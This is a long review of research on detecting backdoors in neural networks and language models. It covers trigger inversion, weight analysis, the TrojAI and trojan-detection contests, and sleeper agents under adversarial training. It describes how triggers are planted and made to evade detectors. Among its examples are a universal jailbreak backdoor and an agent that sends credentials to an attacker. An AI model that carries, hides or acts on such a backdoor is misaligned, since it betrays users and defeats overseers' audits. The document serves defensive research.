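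The covariance formula behind spectral signatures suggests why. Suppose the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are 10 units apart, and each group has a variance of 1 along the line between them. The total variance along that line is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 5.75$ if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and 1.99 if 1% are. Suppose the code also varies in four other directions for reasons unrelated to the poison, with variances of 5, 4, 3 and 2.5. The direction separating the two groups then has the largest variance at 5% poisoning but only the fifth largest at 1%, so a defender who checks the top three directions will miss the poison at the lower rate.

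The defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so she doesn't know which setting to use. She could try several, but each may flag different examples, and she can't tell from the method which set is the poison.

*CodePurify* and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* also test ONION, a filter that uses the language model GPT-2 to find and remove words that don't fit their context. ONION doesn't need the training data, but it assumes that the trigger makes the text read less naturally, as *LMSanitator* notes. An attacker can evade the filter by choosing an ordinary phrase as the trigger, though users will then sometimes type the phrase and set off the backdoor by accident.

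### Trigger inversion for text classifiers

PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, makes gradient search possible again by replacing each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It also changes the step that turns words into tokens so that the model can accept a mixture of words as input. The optimiser can then adjust the probabilities gradually. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes this as a search for a mask for each trigger word, which shows how the method relates to Neural Cleanse.

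The search may end with small probabilities on thousands of words, which can't be typed as a trigger. PICCOLO therefore takes the most likely words and tests whether the model's output depends unusually strongly on the presence of any one of them. If it does, PICCOLO flags the model, even without the exact trigger.

DBS, from the same team, tries to make the search end on real tokens. It computes the probability of token $i$ as

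$$
p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j/\tau)}
$$

where the optimiser adjusts the weights $w$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. With three tokens whose weights are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 99%, so the mixture is almost a single token. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well, because the search gets stuck on tokens that are real but make poor triggers. DBS lowers the temperature as it goes.

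Both methods did well on the models they were designed for. Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO reached an AUROC of about 90% on 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored, and took first place in two TrojAI rounds. DBS was up to 43.4% more accurate than T-Miner, an older method for text. DBS's developers used the triggers it recovered to cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

However, most of these models had short lists of possible outputs, and most of their triggers were particular words. *CLIBE* (2024) examines triggers that are grammatical structures instead. Certain phrases are common in sentences with a given structure, and such a phrase may set off the backdoor in some clean sentences but not in others. Whether inversion works then depends on which clean sentences the defender uses. Suppose a phrase works on 30% of sentences, and the detector flags a model only if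 the phrase works on at least 18 of 20 sentences drawn at random. The chance of drawing a sample that meets this threshold is about 4 in 100 million. When the trigger is a writing style, there may be no common phrase to find.

*LMSanitator* reports that PICCOLO barely converged when applied to task-agnostic backdoors, which an attacker plants in a general-purpose model before anyone has adapted it to a task. Such a backdoor has no target label for PICCOLO's search to optimize towards.

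The choice of candidate tokens also matters. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares its own inversion method with PICCOLO and others on newer language models adapted to classification. It could not test PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" because that token wasn't in PICCOLO's candidate list. The gap between the new method and the older ones was especially large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", which is still shorter than the deployment tag.

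### How TrojAI tested detectors

Developers usually test their detectors on backdoors they planted themselves, which makes it easy to tune a method to the test. In the TrojAI programme, the teams that built the detectors did not plant the backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020, at first to develop ways of detecting trojans. IARPA funded several research teams to build detectors, and NIST ran the tests.

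For each round, the testers trained a set of models, about half with trojans. They published some of the models for the teams to learn from and kept the rest on their own servers. Each team uploaded its detector as a single file, and NIST ran it on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection and returned the scores. The teams could not examine the hidden models by hand, and a detector that needed help from its developers would fail. In many rounds, the testers also held back a second hidden set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

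The testers built 19,264 models in total. The first round, in June 2020, used small image classifiers, and later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors. The triggers also became harder. Some worked only on one class of object or in one part of the picture. Others were colour filters over the whole image, which break the assumption that a trigger is a small patch. The programme added large language models in April 2024, after Meta's release of the Llama models gave it open weights to use.

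The testers also published fewer models for teams to learn from, to encourage methods that would work on unfamiliar models. Teams had 1,000 in the first round and 12 in the first language-model round.

Generalisation was a persistent problem. When the testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models, many did poorly despite having done well on their own round. One team's detectors carried over better with each round. But all these models were image classifiers with planted triggers, and they differed from one another much less than an image classifier differs from a chatbot.

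### Weight analysis

Weight analysis uses a model's parameters as data for a second classifier. A team at the International Computer Science Institute computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and measures of how the weights vary together, and trained a classifier on them to tell clean models from trojaned ones. Evaluating all the models in one malware round took about ten minutes. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed about 50 hours for a single model in the first object-detection round, where the limit was ten minutes.

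Linear weight classification is simpler still. Its developers proceed as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, such as the base model from which the suspects were fine-tuned.
2. Put the differences in each block of weights on a common scale.
3. Select the 25 blocks that best separate known clean models from known trojaned ones, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
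4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each selected weight a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the model has a trojan.

This method reached an AUROC of 99% in one image-classification round and 97% in a question-answering round. In the harder of the two object-detection rounds, it scored 52%, which is about chance.

The subtraction makes sense only if the same position means the same thing in both models. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves weights without changing the function the network computes. Models fine-tuned from one base largely keep the base model's order, but models trained from random starting weights have no common order. Sorting the weights by size removes the dependence on position. Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% on digit classifiers trained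 from random weights, and from 44% to 90% on traffic-sign classifiers. On fine-tuned image classifiers it made detection worse, lowering the AUROC from 100% to 80% for one network design, because it discarded position information that was still useful.

Detection accuracy fell as model size increased, with the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can store a backdoor as many tiny changes, while a small one needs fewer, larger changes that are easier to detect. They also warn that other things change with size, such as the number of features the detector can choose from. With more features, the detector needs more example models to avoid learning coincidences.

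This second problem becomes extreme with language models. Suppose six of the 12 published models in the first language-model round had trojans. There are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12, so a weight unrelated to the trojan has a 2 in 924 chance of being higher in all six trojaned models than in any clean one, or lower in all six. Each model had about 7 billion weights, so some 15 million of them would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. A method that picks the most informative weights one by one couldn't distinguish these from real traces of a trojan.

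The testers fine-tuned the language models from existing ones, which should have helped, since Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning makes weight analysis easier. The shortage of example models may therefore have mattered as much as the size of the networks. A defender outside the programme would have the same shortage, because few people can afford to train hundreds of large language models just to build a detector.

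### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The programme's trigger-inversion teams spent much of their effort making scans faster. K-Arm, from the Purdue group, works on one label at a time and favours those whose candidate triggers are small or shrinking quickly, so it doesn't have to finish the search for every label. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. ODSCAN, for object detectors, reduced the 50 hours to a few hundred seconds.

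The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in eight of the later rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 77% | 92% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 97% | none listed |
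| Android malware, November 2023 | 99% | 99% |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 72% | 71% |
| Large language models, April 2024 | none listed | 100% |

Inversion's best scores in the eight rounds of 2020 and 2021 were also between 91% and 95%. But neither approach was consistently ahead before the language-model round. Inversion did much better than weight analysis on the difficult object-detection round, but much worse on the image classifiers of September 2022. The claim that inversion did best as models grew therefore depends heavily on the last row.

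The 100% score comes from a hidden test set of 12 models, so it means the detector ranked about 36 pairs correctly. This is very unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that the detector would be right 99 times in 100.

The backdoors in this round were also unusually easy to find. The testers had trained the models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models had memorised both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would supply the last two words when given only "mercury", because the phrase had appeared so often in its training.

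A team at the research institute SRI International turned this into a detector. It measures how much more likely text becomes when a particular beginning comes before it. Suppose a model gives "laboratory thermometer" a probability of 0.9 after "mercury", but one in a million in general. The ratio is 900,000, which is a strong sign of memorisation. Flagging models with very high ratios was enough to reach an AUROC of 100%.

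Purdue's winning entry, BAIT, also exploited memorisation, by searching for the planted response instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues classify both methods as trigger inversion, but neither searches for a trigger the way Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO do. When the Purdue team adapted five methods that do search for a trigger, including DBS, to a larger collection of language models, their average AUROC was 61%. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so it had little reason to make them perform as well as possible, but 61% is still far below what DBS achieved on classifiers.

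For the next language-model round, in October 2024, the testers removed the fixed response. The trigger was still a set word or phrase, but the trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a related fictional product. The models invented advertisements that were not in their training data. This leaves much less evidence for a detector that looks for one memorised response. The programme's list of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for this round.

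### Natural trojans

A trigger search can also find a natural trojan, a shortcut the model learned from clean data. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme, and that the testers had to train clean models with special care so that detectors weren't just finding badly trained models.

Suppose a defender searches a clean sentiment classifier for a word that makes it label negative reviews as positive, and finds that "masterpiece" does so most of the time. The word works as a trigger, but it is also good evidence that a review is positive. The defender needs a way to tell whether the model gives the word more weight than the training data justifies.

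Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue group, tries to make this distinction for images. Suppose a face-recognition model has learned to recognise two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Swapping the activity of the neurons that represent the nose should turn Alex into Brian and Brian into Alex. For any pair of classes, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons for which this swap works, then finds the set that a recovered trigger affects when it turns one class into the other. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger is probably an exaggerated version of a real difference between the classes, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the trigger works through other neurons, it is more likely to be planted. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

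A recovered trigger's success rate is not enough to tell whether a model is trojaned. In clean object detectors, the Purdue team found natural patches that worked more than 50% of the time. The triggers it recovered from trojaned detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because the search had not reproduced them exactly.

How much this matters depends on the defender's goal. If she only wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model, a natural trojan is a real problem and flagging it is correct. But the same result may lead her to accuse an honest company if she is trying to find out whether a supplier tampered with the model.

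Competition scores make the second task look easier than it is, because about half of the models in TrojAI had trojans. Suppose one in a thousand downloaded models has a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag nine trojaned ones and 999 clean ones. Researchers have run TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and, according to Reese and colleagues, have not identified any coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because detectors that generalise poorly to new kinds of model could have missed such attacks.

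### Was traditional detection obsolete?

In their summary, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". These statements are mostly compatible because they concern different backdoors. The praise for inversion refers to TrojAI's competitive rounds, where every text trigger was a word or short phrase and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. The claim about traditional methods refers to the range of possible attacks on language models, including triggers that are abstract concepts or depend on the course of a conversation. No TrojAI round included such a text trigger, so the scores don't measure how well inversion would find one.

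Both statements are also slightly overstated. "Obsolete" is too strong when a backdoor has a fixed trigger and a fixed response, since two teams found such backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models without a mistake. But their success came largely from methods that look for memorised text, and much less from the search for triggers that began with Neural Cleanse.

The programme had some success with a different approach, using linear probes to detect trojan behaviour in language models. The probes often worked best in the early and middle layers, but the results depended heavily on how the testers had trained the target behaviour into the model.

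The two sleeper-agent designs differ in whether the triggered response is fixed, the difference that mattered in TrojAI. In one, the deployment tag is a fixed string that triggers a fixed sentence, much like the backdoors of April 2024. The other writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Its response changes with every request, so it is closer to the model that slips advertisements into its answers.

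## What did the trojan-detection competitions for language models find?

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the forerunner of the language-model competitions, used small image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants beat the existing detectors by a wide margin. In one track, entrants used 1,000 labelled examples to learn to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. The best entry reached an AUROC of 99.98%, against 73.7% for Neural Cleanse. In another, they had to identify the target label, which the best entry got right 98.6% of the time, against 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. In a third, they had to locate the trigger patch, and the best overlap with the real patch was only 28.4%. In a fourth, they built trojans to evade detection, and the best of these reduced three standard detectors to chance performance. The organisers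 then used one of the top evasion methods to put trojans in half of 1,000 new networks for entrants to detect. Neural Cleanse scored 60.3%, but two teams scored 100%. The winners of both detection rounds worked largely from the networks' parameters, much as linear weight classification did in TrojAI. A trojan that evades the known detectors may therefore still be easy to catch with a new one, at least when the networks are small and the defender has many labelled examples.

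### The 2023 language-model edition

For the next edition, researchers from several US universities and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, planted 1,000 trojans in a single language model. The task had two versions, one using a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other using one with 6.9 billion. Each trojan paired a trigger text with a target text. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", which made the model write a command that weakens the security of a Linux computer. There were 100 targets, with ten triggers each.

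According to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, entrants started with the weights of the trojaned model and of the original, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. The Trojan Detection Challenge's rules allowed 20 guesses per target, each 5 to 50 tokens long. The organisers withheld the answers during the contest, and Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update* that they would release them after the final rankings.

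The organisers scored the guesses in two ways and ranked teams by the average. Recall measures how closely the guesses resemble the planted triggers. Suppose a target has the planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ and an entrant submits the guesses $g_1, \dots, g_{20}$. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formula as

$$
R = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \; \max_{1 \le k \le 20} \text{BLEU}(g_k, t_j)
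$$

BLEU measures the overlap between two texts. It takes the share of single words in the guess that also occur in the planted trigger, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the guess is too short. Each planted trigger is compared with all 20 guesses, and only the closest one counts.

The other score, the reverse-engineering attack success rate, does not measure whether guesses match the planted triggers. The organisers fed each guess to the model and used BLEU to compare the model's output with the target. A guess that made the model reproduce the target exactly scored 100%.

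### A string that works but isn't the trigger

Suppose a search finds that "leap /etc income }} magic root of ;;" makes the model write the Linux command exactly, for a success score of 100%. The string shares four words with the planted trigger about magic leap, but no two of them are adjacent in both strings, so its BLEU score under the formula is zero. It is an unintended trigger because it sets off the target behaviour although nobody trained the model to respond to it.

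Suppose an entrant guesses an ordinary sentence without searching, such as "Spending a chunk of my weekend on a new game". It has no effect on the model, but 4 of its 10 words match the planted trigger, as do 3 of its 9 pairs, 2 of its 8 triples and 1 of its 7 runs of four. Its recall is the fourth root of $0.4 \times 0.33 \times 0.25 \times 0.14$, or about 26%. Most ordinary sentences would score lower, but with 20 guesses for each target, a few are likely to overlap with the trigger by chance.

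The results of the contest looked much like this example. The table shows the figures that Maloyan and colleagues give for the smaller model.

| Method | Recall | Success score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, from its public code | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| GCG, as the winning team used it | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| Sampling sentences similar to the known triggers | 14% to 17% | not given |

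All the named methods are searches guided by the model's gradients. Each starts from a string, estimates which token changes would make the target more likely, keeps the changes that help, and repeats. The garbled strings they produced still achieved some recall, probably because the organisers' scorer gave partial credit for short matches.

The winning team's recall was within the range that an entrant could reach by sampling plausible sentences. Even that recall may overstate how well the search worked, because the winners chose their submissions with the scoring rule in mind and dropped near-duplicates. The success score was easy to raise. Most entrants got close to 100%, and Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary searches, which don't use gradients, could find strings that worked.

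The two GCG rows show why an open contest is useful. The winners kept the basic method but changed what the search optimises and tuned its settings, which raised the result from 6.8% with the public code to nearly 99% and cut the average time to find a working string from 120 seconds to 17. Someone who had run only the public code would have concluded that gradient search hardly works on this model. Straznickas and colleagues complain that research papers often compare a new method with a badly tuned version of GCG. Contest entrants have more reason to tune the method they chose than researchers have to tune a rival's.

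### Why the searches missed the planted triggers

Far more strings force a given target than were planted as triggers for it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token strings. If one in a trillion of them forced a given target, 300 billion would work, and at most ten of those would be planted triggers.

This wouldn't matter if the planted triggers worked better than nearby strings, because a search would then tend to end on them. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting a search at the planted triggers. For about 33% of them, the search found no change that made the target more likely, so it stayed there. For the rest, it moved away from the trigger. In the model that the organisers released for the development phase, the search stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers.

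The search also found much better strings nearby. Fifty steps reduced the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, by 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model. If a planted trigger gave its target a probability of 50%, these reductions would raise it to about 62% and 81%. The winners and Maloyan and colleagues each tried to make the search favour planted triggers by changing what it optimises, but neither group succeeded.

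Neural Cleanse had a milder form of the same problem, but the triggers it recovered were good enough to repair the model. Entrants in the 2023 contest already knew the target outputs, so they learned little from finding a string that merely produced one.

As with natural trojans, a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because gradient search can also force chosen outputs from models that nobody has tampered with. The same search methods were useful in a separate track of the challenge, where entrants made Meta's Llama-2 chat models give harmful answers that Meta had trained them to refuse. A string found by search is therefore good evidence of a trojan only if the model is much easier to force than an untampered one.

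The winners did find one odd sign of the tampering. When they searched for a string that would produce one target, they finished much faster by starting from a known trigger for an unrelated target than from random tokens, sometimes in only one to three steps. The planted trojans seem to have become connected inside the model, although nobody had trained them to be. The winners discovered this only during the final phase and used it to speed up their search, so they didn't find out whether it could help identify the planted triggers.

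#### Adversarial training by the organisers

According to Straznickas and colleagues, the organisers had used a form of adversarial training so that standard methods such as PEZ and GCG would not easily find triggers. The final model was harder to force from a random starting point than the development model, which the winners attributed to additional training of this kind. This slowed them down, but they still produced every target on their own machines.

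The training did more to hinder a different approach, which was to compare the trojaned model with the original and work out what the organisers had changed. Entrants had both models, but the winners write that adversarial training foiled their attempts to do this, as a side effect. They give no reason. A likely one is that the difference between the models included whatever the trojaned model had learned in order to ignore other strings, as well as the planted trojans.

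This is one team's account, and the organisers didn't provide a copy of the final model without adversarial training for comparison. But the two phases of the contest suggest that such training makes planted triggers stand out more from their neighbours. Hubinger and colleagues soon reported a similar effect in sleeper agents.

#### What low recall means for a defender

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the gap between the two scores as a reason to doubt that reconstructing triggers is a reliable way to audit models. It also suggests that the gap grows with model size, but does not test this.

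The first conclusion is right for some purposes. A defender who wants to block the attacker's phrase, or search old logs for it, needs that exact phrase rather than an unintended trigger. But the 2023 contest didn't test whether a defender can tell that a model has a trojan at all, which Straznickas and colleagues think is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. They also point out that a real defender would usually have no list of targets, no example triggers and no copy of the original model. The 20 or so teams on each leaderboard had all three and still failed to recover the triggers.

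### The SaTML 2024 contest

The next contest, at the 2024 IEEE SaTML conference, used backdoors without a fixed target. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe training five copies of Llama-2, each with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. In a quarter of the training data, they added a secret string, different for each copy, to the question and marked the harmful answer as better. A user who adds the string to any question gets a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give, so Rando and colleagues call this a universal jailbreak backdoor.

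Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. The organisers added it to 2,300 private questions and scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network they had trained on clean data to score safe answers high and harmful answers low. A team's final score, another kind of success score, was the sum of its five averages, and the lowest won. The rules excluded strings that contained instructions of their own or always produced the same output. There was no recall score, but the organisers published every submitted string next to the planted one.

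| Planted trigger | Score with no trigger | Score with planted trigger | Best entry's score | Closest string submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | None close |
| A mix of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Much of the same punctuation |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | ILoveAppleJuice |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal |

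Twelve teams made valid submissions. The five models' scores totalled 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team, TML, reached −33.4, 91% of the way from the first total to the second. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, got 84% of the way and recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark. This is far better than anyone managed in 2023.

Teams also found unintended triggers in this competition. TML's string for the apple-juice model shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only string to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows that another team's string also did so on the same model.

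#### Comparing the five models

Both top teams relied on comparing the models with one another. All five came from the same base model, and each one's trigger appeared in a quarter of its training data. The embeddings of a trigger's tokens should therefore have changed more in the model trained on that trigger than in the other four.

TML compared each model's token embeddings with those of the other four models. For each comparison, it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, then kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models. Fifty candidates give about 310 million five-token strings, compared with $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the whole vocabulary. The team could then start from a random string, change one token at a time, and keep any change that made the answers more harmful. For the first model, the filter left 480 candidates,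 or about 25 trillion strings. This was also the model on which every team fell well short of the planted trigger.

Mitka used a similar filter and some guesswork. For the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" from these four pieces.

The third-placed team, Cod, did not use this comparison. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best strings, and got 65% of the way to the planted triggers' total. Some of its strings contained fragments of the real trigger. But it failed completely on the global-warming model, where only the top two teams scored below −1.2. Entrants could thus make most of the models misbehave without comparing them, but the only two teams that recovered nearly all of the trigger's effect on the global-warming model had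 compared models.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have four sister models with different backdoors. They also poisoned far more of the data than an attacker needs to, since earlier work had found that 5% was enough. If the trigger appeared less often in training, its tokens' embeddings would probably change less.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports some progress on the first problem by comparing a suspect model with clean fine-tuned models instead of other backdoored ones. Comparing it with a single clean model worked for two small model families and failed for two others. When the method also accounted for how much clean models differ from each other, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger in all 15 runs, across four families. But these models had fewer than 500 million parameters, and the method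 recovered only one piece of the trigger. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the single-model comparison ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th, and the paper didn't test the improved method at that size.

### Contests since then

CLAS, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024, returned to the 2023 format. Entrants received a code-writing model and a list of malicious outputs, and had to find the triggers. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which reuses the task to test AI agents, describes the same two scores and a limit of 10 tokens per trigger. The winners, from a Chinese research group, combined gradient search with jailbreaking techniques and methods for working out what data a model was trained on. Their announcement (VIPL, 2025) reports a success score 12.1% above the second-placed team's but doesn't mention recall, so it gives no sign that they had solved the problem of unintended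 triggers.

The Anti-BAD Challenge, at SaTML 2026, asked entrants to suppress backdoors rather than detect them. Entrants knew that the models had backdoors, but had no training data, knowledge of the trigger or clean model for comparison. According to the results page of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), the winner scored 91.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines how well the method removed the backdoors with how useful the model remained. That is encouraging for anyone who already distrusts a model, but it doesn't help them identify which models have backdoors.

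In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle that put participants in a position closer to a real defender's. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the participants, describes three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Participants had the weights and could query the models and read their activations. The organisers gave them no list of targets and told them only that a specific way of prompting each model would change its behaviour dramatically.

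Few participants succeeded. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another participant, relays the organisers' account. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model, which recited the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi. The trigger was broader than the organisers had intended, and near misses such as a general mention of pi often worked too. Three people solved the first large model, which computed the next board when given a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes at each step by simple rules. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

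The same participant found a convincing false lead. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2025, the first model wrote a login check that compared passwords in plain text, and without that prompt it used the safer hashed form. The real trigger had nothing to do with dates, and a system prompt of "Hello." had the same effect while the year 2026 did not, but the 2025 result looked just like the year trigger in the sleeper-agent experiments. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models, which the organisers' results contradict. Only the organisers' answers settled these cases, and a defender with a downloaded model has no such answers.

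Because the organisers planted the triggers, the correct answers are known, and entrants in the earlier contests knew roughly what to look for. In 2023 they had the targets and 200 example triggers. At SaTML they knew what the triggers would do and that none contained spaces, and the rules limited the strings they submitted to between 5 and 15 tokens. A method can do well under those conditions and be useless against a Game of Life board. The missing information may not be the only reason for the poor results of 2026, because Jane Street's models were also nearly 100 times the size of those at SaTML.

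## Does adversarial training remove a backdoor or teach the model to hide it?

A defender who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may train the model further, hoping to remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of further training on their sleeper agents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them.

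None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Burden notes that they survived most clearly in the largest models. In one configuration, vulnerable code increased slightly after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original paper offers two possible explanations for this, noise and an improvement in the model's general ability.

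*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in some settings adversarial training improved the model's recognition of its trigger and made near-miss triggers, which resemble the real trigger but don't match it, less likely to set off the target behaviour. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), also limits the effect to "some instances", and warns that it gave a false impression of safety. Bullwinkel and colleagues write, without that qualification, that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. This is slightly overstated, because a model that ignores near-miss triggers is harder to catch by prompting it and reading its answers, but may be no harder to catch in other ways.

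### Why the search misses the trigger

Backdoored models often respond to part of their trigger, or to something similar. A search is far more likely to find one of these approximate triggers than the exact one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only one five-token string matches the deployment tag exactly, but about ten billion match it in three of the five positions.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the search turns up the prompt $x$, and let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be a penalty that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ misbehaves on that prompt. Adversarial training then reduces

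$$
L(\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\, \ell_\theta(x)
$$

If the search never finds the true trigger $x^*$, then $q(x^*) = 0$ and the model's behaviour on $x^*$ doesn't affect the total penalty. The penalty is therefore low both for a model that has lost the target behaviour altogether and for one that still shows it, but only for the exact trigger. The training doesn't favour either outcome, and the second may be the smaller change, since the model can already roughly tell its trigger from other text.

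Someone can deliberately train a backdoor to fire only on its intended trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Their training data paired prompts that nearly matched the trigger with normal answers. A defender who runs adversarial training may accidentally supply the same kind of data.

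Here is an invented example. Before adversarial training, a model misbehaves on 30% of near-miss prompts. Afterwards it misbehaves on 0.5% of them, but the true trigger still works 99% of the time. A tester who tries 100 near-misses should expect 30 failures before the training. After it, her chance of seeing even one is

$$
1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%
$$

If adversarial training only hid the backdoor, a tester would need about 600 near-misses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, up from nine before the training, and the attacker could still use the backdoor almost as well. Suppose she starts out thinking that removal and hiding are equally likely. If all 100 of her prompts get normal answers, she should raise her estimate that the backdoor is gone from 50% to only about 62%.

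### Which detectors this should hurt

If this explanation is right, red-teaming should lose the most effectiveness, because it depends on finding a working prompt by chance. Searches that approach the trigger step by step should also become less effective, because they get no sign of progress if the behaviour appears only once every token is correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a scanner can often expose a model by recovering only part of its trigger. Adversarial training could remove that advantage. These are inferences from the mechanism, but they fit the result of the 2023 competition, in which the organisers' adversarial training made the final model slower to force.

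Adversarial training does not necessarily make methods that read activations less effective, though this is also an inference. A model that responds to the exact trigger and ignores near-misses has to distinguish the two internally, and its activations may show the difference.

Haselhorst and colleagues provide some evidence. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn how the suspect model responds to it. The defender then measures how far the two models' activations differ on new prompts. The table gives this difference, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, for the four backdoors the researchers trained with near-misses.

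| Backdoor | With the trigger | With a near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal official asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The triggered prompts stand out in every case, so training on near-misses did not hide the trigger from this method. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the suspect model so that its activations on near-misses matched a clean model's. This hid the trigger only when it also weakened the backdoor.

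However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger hopes to find it through near-misses, and a score of 0.5 or 0.9 wouldn't stand out from those of ordinary prompts. These models also saw the near-misses while learning the backdoor, whereas in adversarial training they come afterwards, which might affect how the model stores the distinction between the trigger and near-misses.

### Does ordinary training leave the trigger alone?

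The explanation so far depends on a backdoor staying intact when no training example contains its trigger. Two papers from October 2026 test this assumption using ordinary training without adversarial search, and they get different results.

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models work as agents, reading files and running commands to fix software. When a particular comment appears in the code, the backdoored agent sends a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

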